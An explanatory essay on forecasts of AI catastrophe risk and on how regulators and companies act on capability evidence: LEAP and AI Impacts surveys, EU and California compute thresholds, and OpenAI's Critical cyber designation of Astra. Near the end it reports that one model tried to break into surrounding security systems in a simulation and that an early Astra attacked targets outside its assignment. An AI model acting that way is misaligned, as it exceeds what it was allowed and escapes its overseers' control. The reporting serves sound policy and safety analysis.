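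Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median forecast was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it didn't beat trend extrapolation either. Many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen, which made the simple rules hard to beat. The result is a good reason to extrapolate when nothing better is available, but it doesn't show that extrapolation can predict rare disasters, because a rule that always predicts no nuclear attack would get a nearly perfect score in every year before an attack.

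Accuracy on the short-term questions does not show whose view of catastrophe to trust. Superforecasters underestimated AI progress by more than the experts did, and in the original tournament they also gave AI a much lower chance of causing extinction by 2100 (a median of 0.38%, compared with the experts' 3%). But across all participants, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between this accuracy and beliefs about existential risk. None of the 38 questions tested whether anyone could predict how an AI catastrophe might come about, so someone who was wrong about mathematics scores could still be right about how hard it would be for AI to cause extinction.

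Forecasters seem to have kept underestimating capability. The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in April and May the median expert expected the best 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR had already added a model with an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours.

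### Slow and rapid progress

In its next survey, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the panel gave conditional forecasts, which are probabilities given on the assumption that something else happens. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines a catastrophe as the death within five years of more than 10% of the people alive at the start, which today would mean over 800 million people. These are the median expert's estimates of the chance that AI causes one:

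| By the end of | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

With these estimates we can put numbers into the formula for how evidence about capability affects the probability of catastrophe. If slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities, the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 would be

P(C) = 2% + P(rapid) × (10% − 2%)

By the panel's estimates, someone who gives rapid progress a 25% chance should put the risk of catastrophe at 4%. If new evidence about the trend raises that chance to 50%, the risk rises to 6%, and if she becomes certain of rapid progress, it rises to 10%. A capability trend can therefore be substantial evidence of catastrophe, multiplying the estimated risk by 2.5, but catastrophe remains unlikely even if rapid progress is certain.

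The panel's scenarios also included moderate progress, which this calculation leaves out. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk under moderate progress is 5%. Moving 25 percentage points of probability from slow to rapid progress raises the risk by 2 points, but moving them from moderate to rapid progress raises it by only 1.25 points. Anyone who had already ruled out slow progress should therefore raise their risk estimate less on news of rapid progress.

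Combining median forecasts also doesn't always give the median overall risk. For example, three experts might all think there is no risk without rapid progress. The first gives rapid progress a 10% chance and says it would bring a 30% risk, so her estimate of the overall risk is 3%. The second says 50% and 2%, which makes 1%, and the third says 90% and 10%, which makes 9%. Their median overall risk is 3%, but multiplying the median chance of rapid progress (50%) by the median risk it would bring (10%) gives 5%.

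The panel also does not give a probability of rapid progress that can be put directly into the formula. As a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* explains, the average expert predicted that 23% of panellists would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario fitted best. An expert who was sure progress would be moderate, but expected 23% of the panel to misjudge it, would give the same answer.

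The scenarios describe AI in 2030, so slow progress also leaves room for highly capable AI after that. In the spring survey, the median expert thought it 80% likely that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence existed. The 2% risk under slow progress therefore includes catastrophes from highly capable AI that arrives later in the century. The 8-percentage-point gap partly reflects getting such AI early, and the difference between having it and never having it could be larger. Forecasters on both sides wrote that faster progress adds to the risk because it leaves society less time to adapt.

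The panel doesn't seem to have expected capable AI to prevent many catastrophes from other causes. With rapid progress, the median expert put the risk of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%, which leaves about 5% for causes other than AI. With slow progress, experts attributed roughly 30% of the total risk to AI. If the risk from AI is 2%, the total is a little under 7%, which again leaves about 5% for other causes. This arithmetic also mixes medians, so the results are only approximate.

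### Smaller catastrophes

The estimates are much higher for less severe events. The median expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster a 70% chance, that a single AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. The public gave it a 35% chance. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from a cyberattack or from errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure, neither of which requires an AI system with hostile goals.

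For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk over the five years from late 2025. They defined a catastrophe as more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion of damage, or comparable harm to something like democracy. The experts thought that 18 of the 24 risks each had at least a 10% chance of becoming catastrophic if organisations carried on as usual. They gave dangerous capabilities, such as deception and hacking, the highest expected severity and a 21.5% chance of catastrophe.

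LEAP's median expert gave at most a 1% chance of a catastrophe by 2030. The lower bar accounts for much of the difference, but probably not all of it. LEAP's experts gave at most a 25% chance of even the smaller event by 2031. Saeri and colleagues also recruited different people and used averages, which a few very high answers can raise. The estimates for their 24 risks can't simply be added together, because the risks overlap. For example, an AI system that helped somebody make a biological weapon could belong under dangerous capabilities or weapons.

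Their study also compared business as usual with practical safety measures. With the measures in place, the experts still gave all 24 risks more than a 5% chance of catastrophe, but only five more than 10%. So they expected precautions to reduce the danger over the same five years, but not to remove it.

### More fraud and longer lives

LEAP also asked about the losses from online crime that people report to the FBI, which were $20.9 billion in 2025. The median expert expected them to reach $46 billion in 2031 with slow AI progress and $70 billion with rapid progress. Losses would more than double even with slow progress, so faster progress accounts for only about half of the increase forecast in the rapid scenario. Even the $70 billion forecast implies average growth of about 22% a year, less than the 26% growth in 2025.

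For 2026, the experts expected losses of $25 billion in the slow scenario and $31 billion in the rapid one. The gap is odd because both scenarios describe what AI can do in 2030, and nearly half of 2026 had already passed when the experts answered. Rapid progress by 2030 makes it more likely that AI was already improving quickly in 2026, but that seems a weak reason for a 24% difference in that year's losses. Some respondents may have taken "rapid" to mean that everything to do with AI should be bigger.

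Experts' forecasts of good outcomes also varied with the pace of AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers a survey that ran from 16 June to 7 July. About 2.5 million people died of tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2023. The median expert expected 1.65 million such deaths in 2050 with slow progress but only 500,000 with rapid progress. American life expectancy, now 79, would reach 85 by 2100 in the slow scenario and 95 in the rapid one. Rich economies, which have grown by about 2% a year for two decades, would grow by 5% in 2050 with rapid progress.

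The expected harms and benefits can be of similar size. Adding 8 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 800 million people means at least 64 million more expected deaths by 2100. Preventing 1.15 million deaths a year from the three diseases would save about as many lives in 56 years. Neither figure is complete, since a catastrophe could kill far more than a tenth of humanity and AI could help cure other diseases. But someone who hears only that AI will become very capable should expect both the harms and the benefits to grow.

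However, forecasters expected people's average rating of their own lives to stay almost flat until 2040, whether AI progress was slow or rapid. The worldwide average was 5.44 out of 10 in 2025.

### Dates moved, but did the risk?

AI Impacts, the research group that Grace leads, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It asks when there will be a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Since 2022 it has also asked for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the fourth survey, which researchers answered in December 2024 and AI Impacts published in September 2026.

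| Survey | Even chance of high-level machine intelligence | Median probability of extinction or similar |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | not asked in this form |
| 2022 | 2059 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2047 | 5% |
| 2024 | 2042 | 10% |

The expected date and the median risk didn't move together. Between 2022 and 2023, the date came 12 years closer while the risk stayed the same. The next year, the date moved by only five years and the risk doubled.

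But that doubling probably exaggerates the change in opinion. People tend to answer such questions with round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when a few of them change their minds. Across three versions of the 2024 question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%. If two in every hundred had said 5% instead, the median would have been below 10%. The average answer rose much less, from 16.2% in 2023 to 18.3%.

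Small differences in who answers, or in the question, can have the same effect. In 2022 the median respondent gave a 10% chance of extinction or similar from people losing control of AI, but only 5% for AI causing it in any way, which should be at least as likely. Grace (2022) suggested that this might be because different people answered the two questions and the median was close to the boundary between answers of 5% and 10%. Dates are even more sensitive to wording. In the 2024 survey, the median date by which machines could take over every task was 2042, but for every occupation it was 2098.

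The choice of respondents can matter even more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard University event about AI risk gave an average answer of 50.5% to a similar question before the event began. People who attend such an event are likely to be unusually worried. AI Impacts invites researchers who have published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal, but only about 10% replied to its latest survey. The survey probably also under-represents people at the top AI companies, which now publish less of their research in those venues.

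Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey because he thought many questions were asked from the point of view of people who expect disaster. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* notes that some questions required respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist at some point. Making that assumption is a reasonable way to separate beliefs about capability from beliefs about its effects, but the answers aren't estimates of the overall risk.

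### Where economists disagree

Forecasts of ordinary economic effects also separate capability from its consequences. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. Participants gave the probability of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, then predicted growth and employment in each case. The researchers told them that the scenarios described what AI could do, not how widely people would use it.

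They then used a variance decomposition, which divides the spread in people's forecasts by source. Suppose economists agree that growth will be 2% a year without rapid AI progress, but disagree about how likely rapid progress is (some say 20%, others 40%) and how fast the economy would grow if it happened (some say 3% a year, others 8%).

| Chance of rapid progress | Forecast if it brings 3% growth | Forecast if it brings 8% growth |
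|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.2% | 3.2% |
| 40% | 2.4% | 4.4% |

The forecast changes by 0.2 or 1.2 percentage points down a column and by 1 or 2 across a row. In this invented example, most of the disagreement comes from beliefs about what rapid progress would do.

Karger and colleagues also found that, in their data on long-run economic outcomes, differing beliefs about the effects of highly capable AI explained most of the experts' disagreement. Differing beliefs about the pace of AI progress explained less. The researchers contrast this with Cunningham's argument that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how fast capability will grow.

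Economists' predictions for the American economy were fairly close together when they allowed for every scenario, but the range of outcomes they considered plausible widened when they assumed that AI progress would be rapid. Learning how fast AI will improve could therefore make them less sure of their forecasts. Experts might agree more, or less, about economic growth than about catastrophe, but the sceptics and the concerned participants of 2023 also disagreed mostly about things other than whether powerful AI would arrive.

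## Acting on capability before harm is shown

In the 2023 study, the sceptics put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.12% and the concerned group put it at 20%. Governments and companies have to decide what to do about new models while people still disagree this much. They can sometimes decide without settling the argument, because a precaution can be worth taking even if the disaster it guards against probably won't happen.

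### When precaution is worth the cost

Suppose (with invented numbers) that a new model might cause a disaster costing $500 billion. On average, a precaution saves more than it costs if

cost of the precaution < p × r × $500 billion

where p is the probability of the disaster without the precaution, and r is the share of that probability that the precaution removes. From this we can work out how likely the disaster has to be before each measure is worthwhile.

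| Precaution | Cost | Share of risk removed | Worthwhile if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| One more month of testing | $20 million | 20% | 0.02% |
| Restricted access for a year | $1 billion | 50% | 0.4% |
| Permanent ban | $200 billion | 100% | 40% |

Someone who puts the risk from this model at 0.1% and someone who puts it at 20% should both want the extra testing and oppose the ban. They disagree only about restricting access. The European Union's AI Act also defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, according to the European Commission's *Article 3* page.

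The usual objection is that this reasoning can justify almost anything if the imagined harm is large enough. If we value each of 8 billion lives at $10 million, human extinction costs $80 quadrillion, and a one-in-a-billion chance of it has an expected cost of $80 million. Anyone can invent a story with a one-in-a-billion chance of being true, and critics can't prove that the real chance is lower. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that precautions carry risks too, so a strict rule against taking risks would also forbid the precautions. For example, delaying a model that could have helped develop a vaccine may lead to more deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about using such probabilities in policy also apply here.

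The objection mostly doesn't apply to cheap, reversible measures. The extra testing in the example is worthwhile at a probability of 1 in 5,000, which is far from one in a billion, and it would still be worthwhile if the disaster did a tenth of the damage and had a 1% chance of happening. If the tests find nothing, the developer releases the model a month late. A developer who waits can still publish the model's parameters later, but one who has published them can't get the copies back.

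But many small burdens may add up to a large one if governments adopt a hundred such measures, and governments don't always withdraw temporary rules on time. People who think only a long halt to AI development would be enough also can't rely on this reply. A long halt would be a large burden, so they need evidence that catastrophe is fairly likely, or that the halt would be less of a burden than their opponents think.

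### Europe's compute threshold

A regulator can't choose which models to examine based on harm that hasn't happened yet. Under the AI Act, the Commission starts instead with training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. A common estimate is six operations per parameter for each token (a small piece of text) in the training data. By that estimate, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes about 10²⁵ operations.

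According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026, EU law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. A model with such capabilities counts as having "systemic risk", and its developer has to test it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from cyberattack.

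The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to these high-impact capabilities that has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread widely through products built on the models. The impact can come from a model's reach or from its actual or reasonably foreseeable effects on, for example, public health, security or fundamental rights. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths, amount of damage or probability. The rule relies on two inferences, from compute to capability and from capability to risk.

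A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, according to the Commission's *Article 52* page. The developer can then dispute the classification by arguing that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which aren't legally binding, put the burden of proof on the developer. Its duties continue while the Commission considers the case.

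The Commission counts safeguards towards the developer's duty to reduce risk, but doesn't accept them as a reason to exempt a model from the classification. This makes sense because safeguards can fail, and the classification is supposed to identify the models that need them.

A developer can submit forecasts of a model's benchmark scores based on scaling analyses, but these forecasts are more reliable for average performance than for a particular dangerous ability.

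Because which models count as "most advanced" depends on the best models at the time, a new model that hacks as well as last year's best could fall outside the definition, unless the European Commission designates it on other grounds. That would be reasonable if defences had caught up by then. The Commission mentions society's adaptation to AI as a reason the list of models may change, but defences may not improve as fast as the best models do.

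The Commission has had the power to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, some about safety, security and independent testing.

### California's definition of catastrophe

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, defines the harm much more precisely. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) describes a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight,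 or escaping its developer's control.

SB 53's threshold of 50 deaths was a political choice. An earlier version of the bill set the threshold at more than 100, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. Both numbers are far below the threshold in LEAP's definition of catastrophe, which requires about 16 million times as many deaths as SB 53's.

SB 53 still uses compute to decide which developers it covers. It applies to those who train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. That threshold is ten times the European one. Developers with revenue above $500 million a year have the heaviest duties. They must publish their methods for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, and summarise the results when they release a model. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours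 if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

So a model trained with 10²⁵ operations could pose the risk the law describes, yet its developer would have none of these duties. The legislature acknowledged in the law's findings that smaller companies' models might one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation. A later analysis for the California State Assembly lists the exclusion of models below the compute threshold among several changes that addressed opponents' concerns. Legislators also dropped a requirement for independent audits. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions.

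### Is compute a good stand-in?

Sara Hooker's *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) makes the best-known case against rules that apply to models above a set amount of training compute. Hooker, who then led research at the AI company Cohere's non-profit lab, argued that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly. Newer small models often beat older models many times their size because developers have found better data and training methods. Developers can also improve a finished model without adding to its training compute, by giving it tools or more time to work on each answer.

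A fixed threshold can therefore miss models with dangerous abilities and catch less advanced ones. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability every year, an ability that takes 4 × 10²⁵ operations today will take 5 × 10²⁴ in three years, half the European threshold. Meanwhile, cheaper chips let more developers cross the threshold with models that are far from the most advanced. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass 10²⁵ within months and that the Commission hadn't committed to an update. The threshold was still 10²⁵ in July.

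California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had used a similar argument in 2024 when he vetoed an earlier AI safety bill, SB 1047. He warned that focusing on the largest models could give people a false sense of security, since smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which also uses compute to decide which models it covers.

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), but only as a first filter. A developer can estimate compute before training begins, and outsiders can check it more easily than most facts about a model. A compute threshold also doesn't require agreement on which dangerous abilities to test for. Heim and Koessler thought that a high figure should lead to a closer examination of the model, whose results should determine which precautions the developer takes.

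The Commission takes much the same view in its guidelines, which describe compute as an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capability but the most suitable one for now. Under the guidelines, a model trained only to play chess isn't a general-purpose model, even if its developer used ten times the compute that normally indicates one.

Compute can work as a filter despite many false alarms if the next test is easy to run and accurate. Missing a dangerous model is a much worse error, because nobody then runs the next test. Hooker suggests thresholds that change over time, combined with other measures of risk. This would help prevent such misses, but it would also make it harder for a developer to know in advance whether the rules apply. Regular updates to the threshold seem worthwhile despite that drawback.

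### What OpenAI measured in Astra

Before release, AI companies can directly measure a model's dangerous capabilities but not the harm it might cause. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in 2023, sets capability levels in fields such as biology and cybersecurity and links them to safeguards. A model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws (zero-days) in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal.

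In August, OpenAI paused some work on GPT-6 Astra and restricted the model's access to networks and tools because the company couldn't rule out that the model had reached a critical level of cyber capability (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI took these precautions on weak evidence, before it had decided whether the model had reached that level.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) describes the further tests. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Since Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web programs. Astra did much better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two zero-days that nobody had given it. In tests led by experts, it broke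 out of a hardened browser's protections when the browser opened a web page. It also combined several new flaws in an operating system to gain full control from an ordinary user's account.

OpenAI inferred from these results that Astra meets the Critical threshold. The published evidence is strong for the systems tested, but the first condition refers to "many" critical systems, and the two expert tests OpenAI describes covered one browser and one operating system. The inference is reasonable, because an expert who can break into both can probably break into others, but it goes beyond the measurements. It also concerns only what the model can do.

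OpenAI tested the model's safeguards and behaviour separately. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At Astra's rate, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would still have a 59% chance of getting at least one through. OpenAI has other layers of protection, such as extra restrictions on suspicious accounts and software that monitors for misuse, so the chance of a successful attack should be lower.

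OpenAI also gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra very hard hacking tasks in a simulation where they could instead try to break into the surrounding security systems. Sol tried in 56% of the tests and Astra never did. But AISI found the opposite in its own simulation, where an early version of Astra attacked targets outside its assignment more than four times as often as Sol. A model may learn to avoid one forbidden shortcut and still take another. These results support classifying Astra as highly capable much more strongly than they support any single estimate of how it will behave.

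The designation didn't prevent the release. OpenAI concluded that its safeguards reduced the risk enough, and in its *Safety overview* (2026) it announced the launch on 3 September, two days after the designation. It initially limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. OpenAI also warned that the safeguards might stop ordinary users' legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). This disruption is mostly reversible, since OpenAI can loosen a filter that proves too strict.

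The main weakness of such a policy is that the company that profits from the release also writes the threshold, runs most of the tests and judges the safeguards. The two conditions for Critical are at least specific enough for an outside tester to check.

### How much evidence is enough?

Some researchers think regulators should first ask for evidence of marginal risk, the extra danger a model creates beyond that of existing technology. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed this in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), a paper about models whose parameters anyone can download. They found that many studies of AI misuse hadn't compared the model with tools people already had, such as a search engine. Without that comparison, a regulator might restrict a model for providing information that people can already find in any library.

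SB 53 includes a version of this test. Information from a model doesn't count towards catastrophic risk if people can get it in much the same form from a public source other than a foundation model. Without the exception for foundation models, each developer could compare its new model with existing ones and truthfully say that it adds only a little risk, even though ten releases that each raise the risk by 5% would raise it by 63% in total.

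Proof of marginal risk can also be very hard to obtain. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues looked for such evidence, but it could easily have missed a moderate benefit, and it tested models that developers soon replaced. If regulators had to wait for a positive result from such trials, the evidence would often concern models that few people still used.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. They point out that defenders of tobacco around 1965 and of fossil fuels around 1985 also called for more evidence, which helped delay regulation. They want regulators to start by making evidence easier to find, and they list 15 goals for doing so. They judge that the EU, the United States, China and four other countries could all do substantially more.

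Fossil fuels in 1985 are a closer precedent for AI than tobacco in 1965. Scientists understood how burning fossil fuels warms the climate, while most of the damage had not yet happened. By 1965, doctors had already linked smoking to large numbers of deaths, so the tobacco industry was disputing harm that people could observe. But Casper and colleagues chose cases in which the warnings were right. An industry also asks for more evidence when the warnings are wrong, so we can infer little about the danger from the request.

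The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after his veto and which SB 53 cites, counts simulations, adversarial tests and comparisons with other industries as evidence, along with observed harm. It gives the example of a nuclear weapon, which nobody has to watch explode to know that it would do enormous damage. That example works because physicists have a well-tested theory of the explosion. For AI, it is a stronger argument for acting on a demonstrated ability to break into browsers than for acting on a prediction about the goals of future systems.

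Much of this dispute is easier to resolve if the standard of evidence depends on the measure. Courts already require less evidence to authorise a search than to convict. A duty to report incidents is like a search, because it imposes a fairly small burden and produces evidence for later decisions. Most of SB 53's duties are of this kind. A long ban on a useful model needs a much stronger case, and it is more reasonable to demand proof of marginal risk before imposing one.

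### Planning without a single probability

A government can also prepare for several futures without deciding how likely each one is. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five possible futures for British officials to test their policies against. The scenarios combine six uncertainties, including capability, security and how widely people adopt AI. The office deliberately gave no likelihoods and left out any new action by the British government, so that officials could see what each policy would change.

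Capability and security vary separately in these scenarios. In "Open Frontier", AI progress slows, but many harms are hard to contain with security measures. In "Augmented Growth", progress continues and systems are mostly secure. An official who planned only for faster or slower progress in capability would miss the security problems in "Open Frontier".

One way to choose between policies without assigning probabilities is to compare their regret, the difference between what a choice costs and what the best choice would have cost in the same future. Suppose a water company is deciding what to do about its old control systems. The table gives the total cost of each choice, including damage, in millions of pounds. The figures are invented.

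| Choice | Slow progress, good security | Slow progress, poor security | Rapid progress, poor security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 60 | 150 |
| Isolate the most important systems | 5 | 20 | 60 |
| Replace everything | 40 | 40 | 40 |

Doing nothing could leave the company £110 million worse off than the best choice, and replacing everything could leave it £40 million worse off. Isolating the most important systems would leave it at most £20 million worse off, so that option has the smallest maximum regret. The company can reach this decision even if its engineers disagree completely about the future of AI.

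The planners would still need to agree on the rule. A manager who cares only about the worst possible bill would replace everything, because that choice never costs more than £40 million. The choice also depends on which scenarios they include. If someone adds a far-fetched scenario in which an attack on the old systems costs £10 billion unless the company has replaced them all, that scenario alone determines the choice under either rule. To leave it out, the planners have to judge it too unlikely to matter, which requires a rough estimate of its probability.
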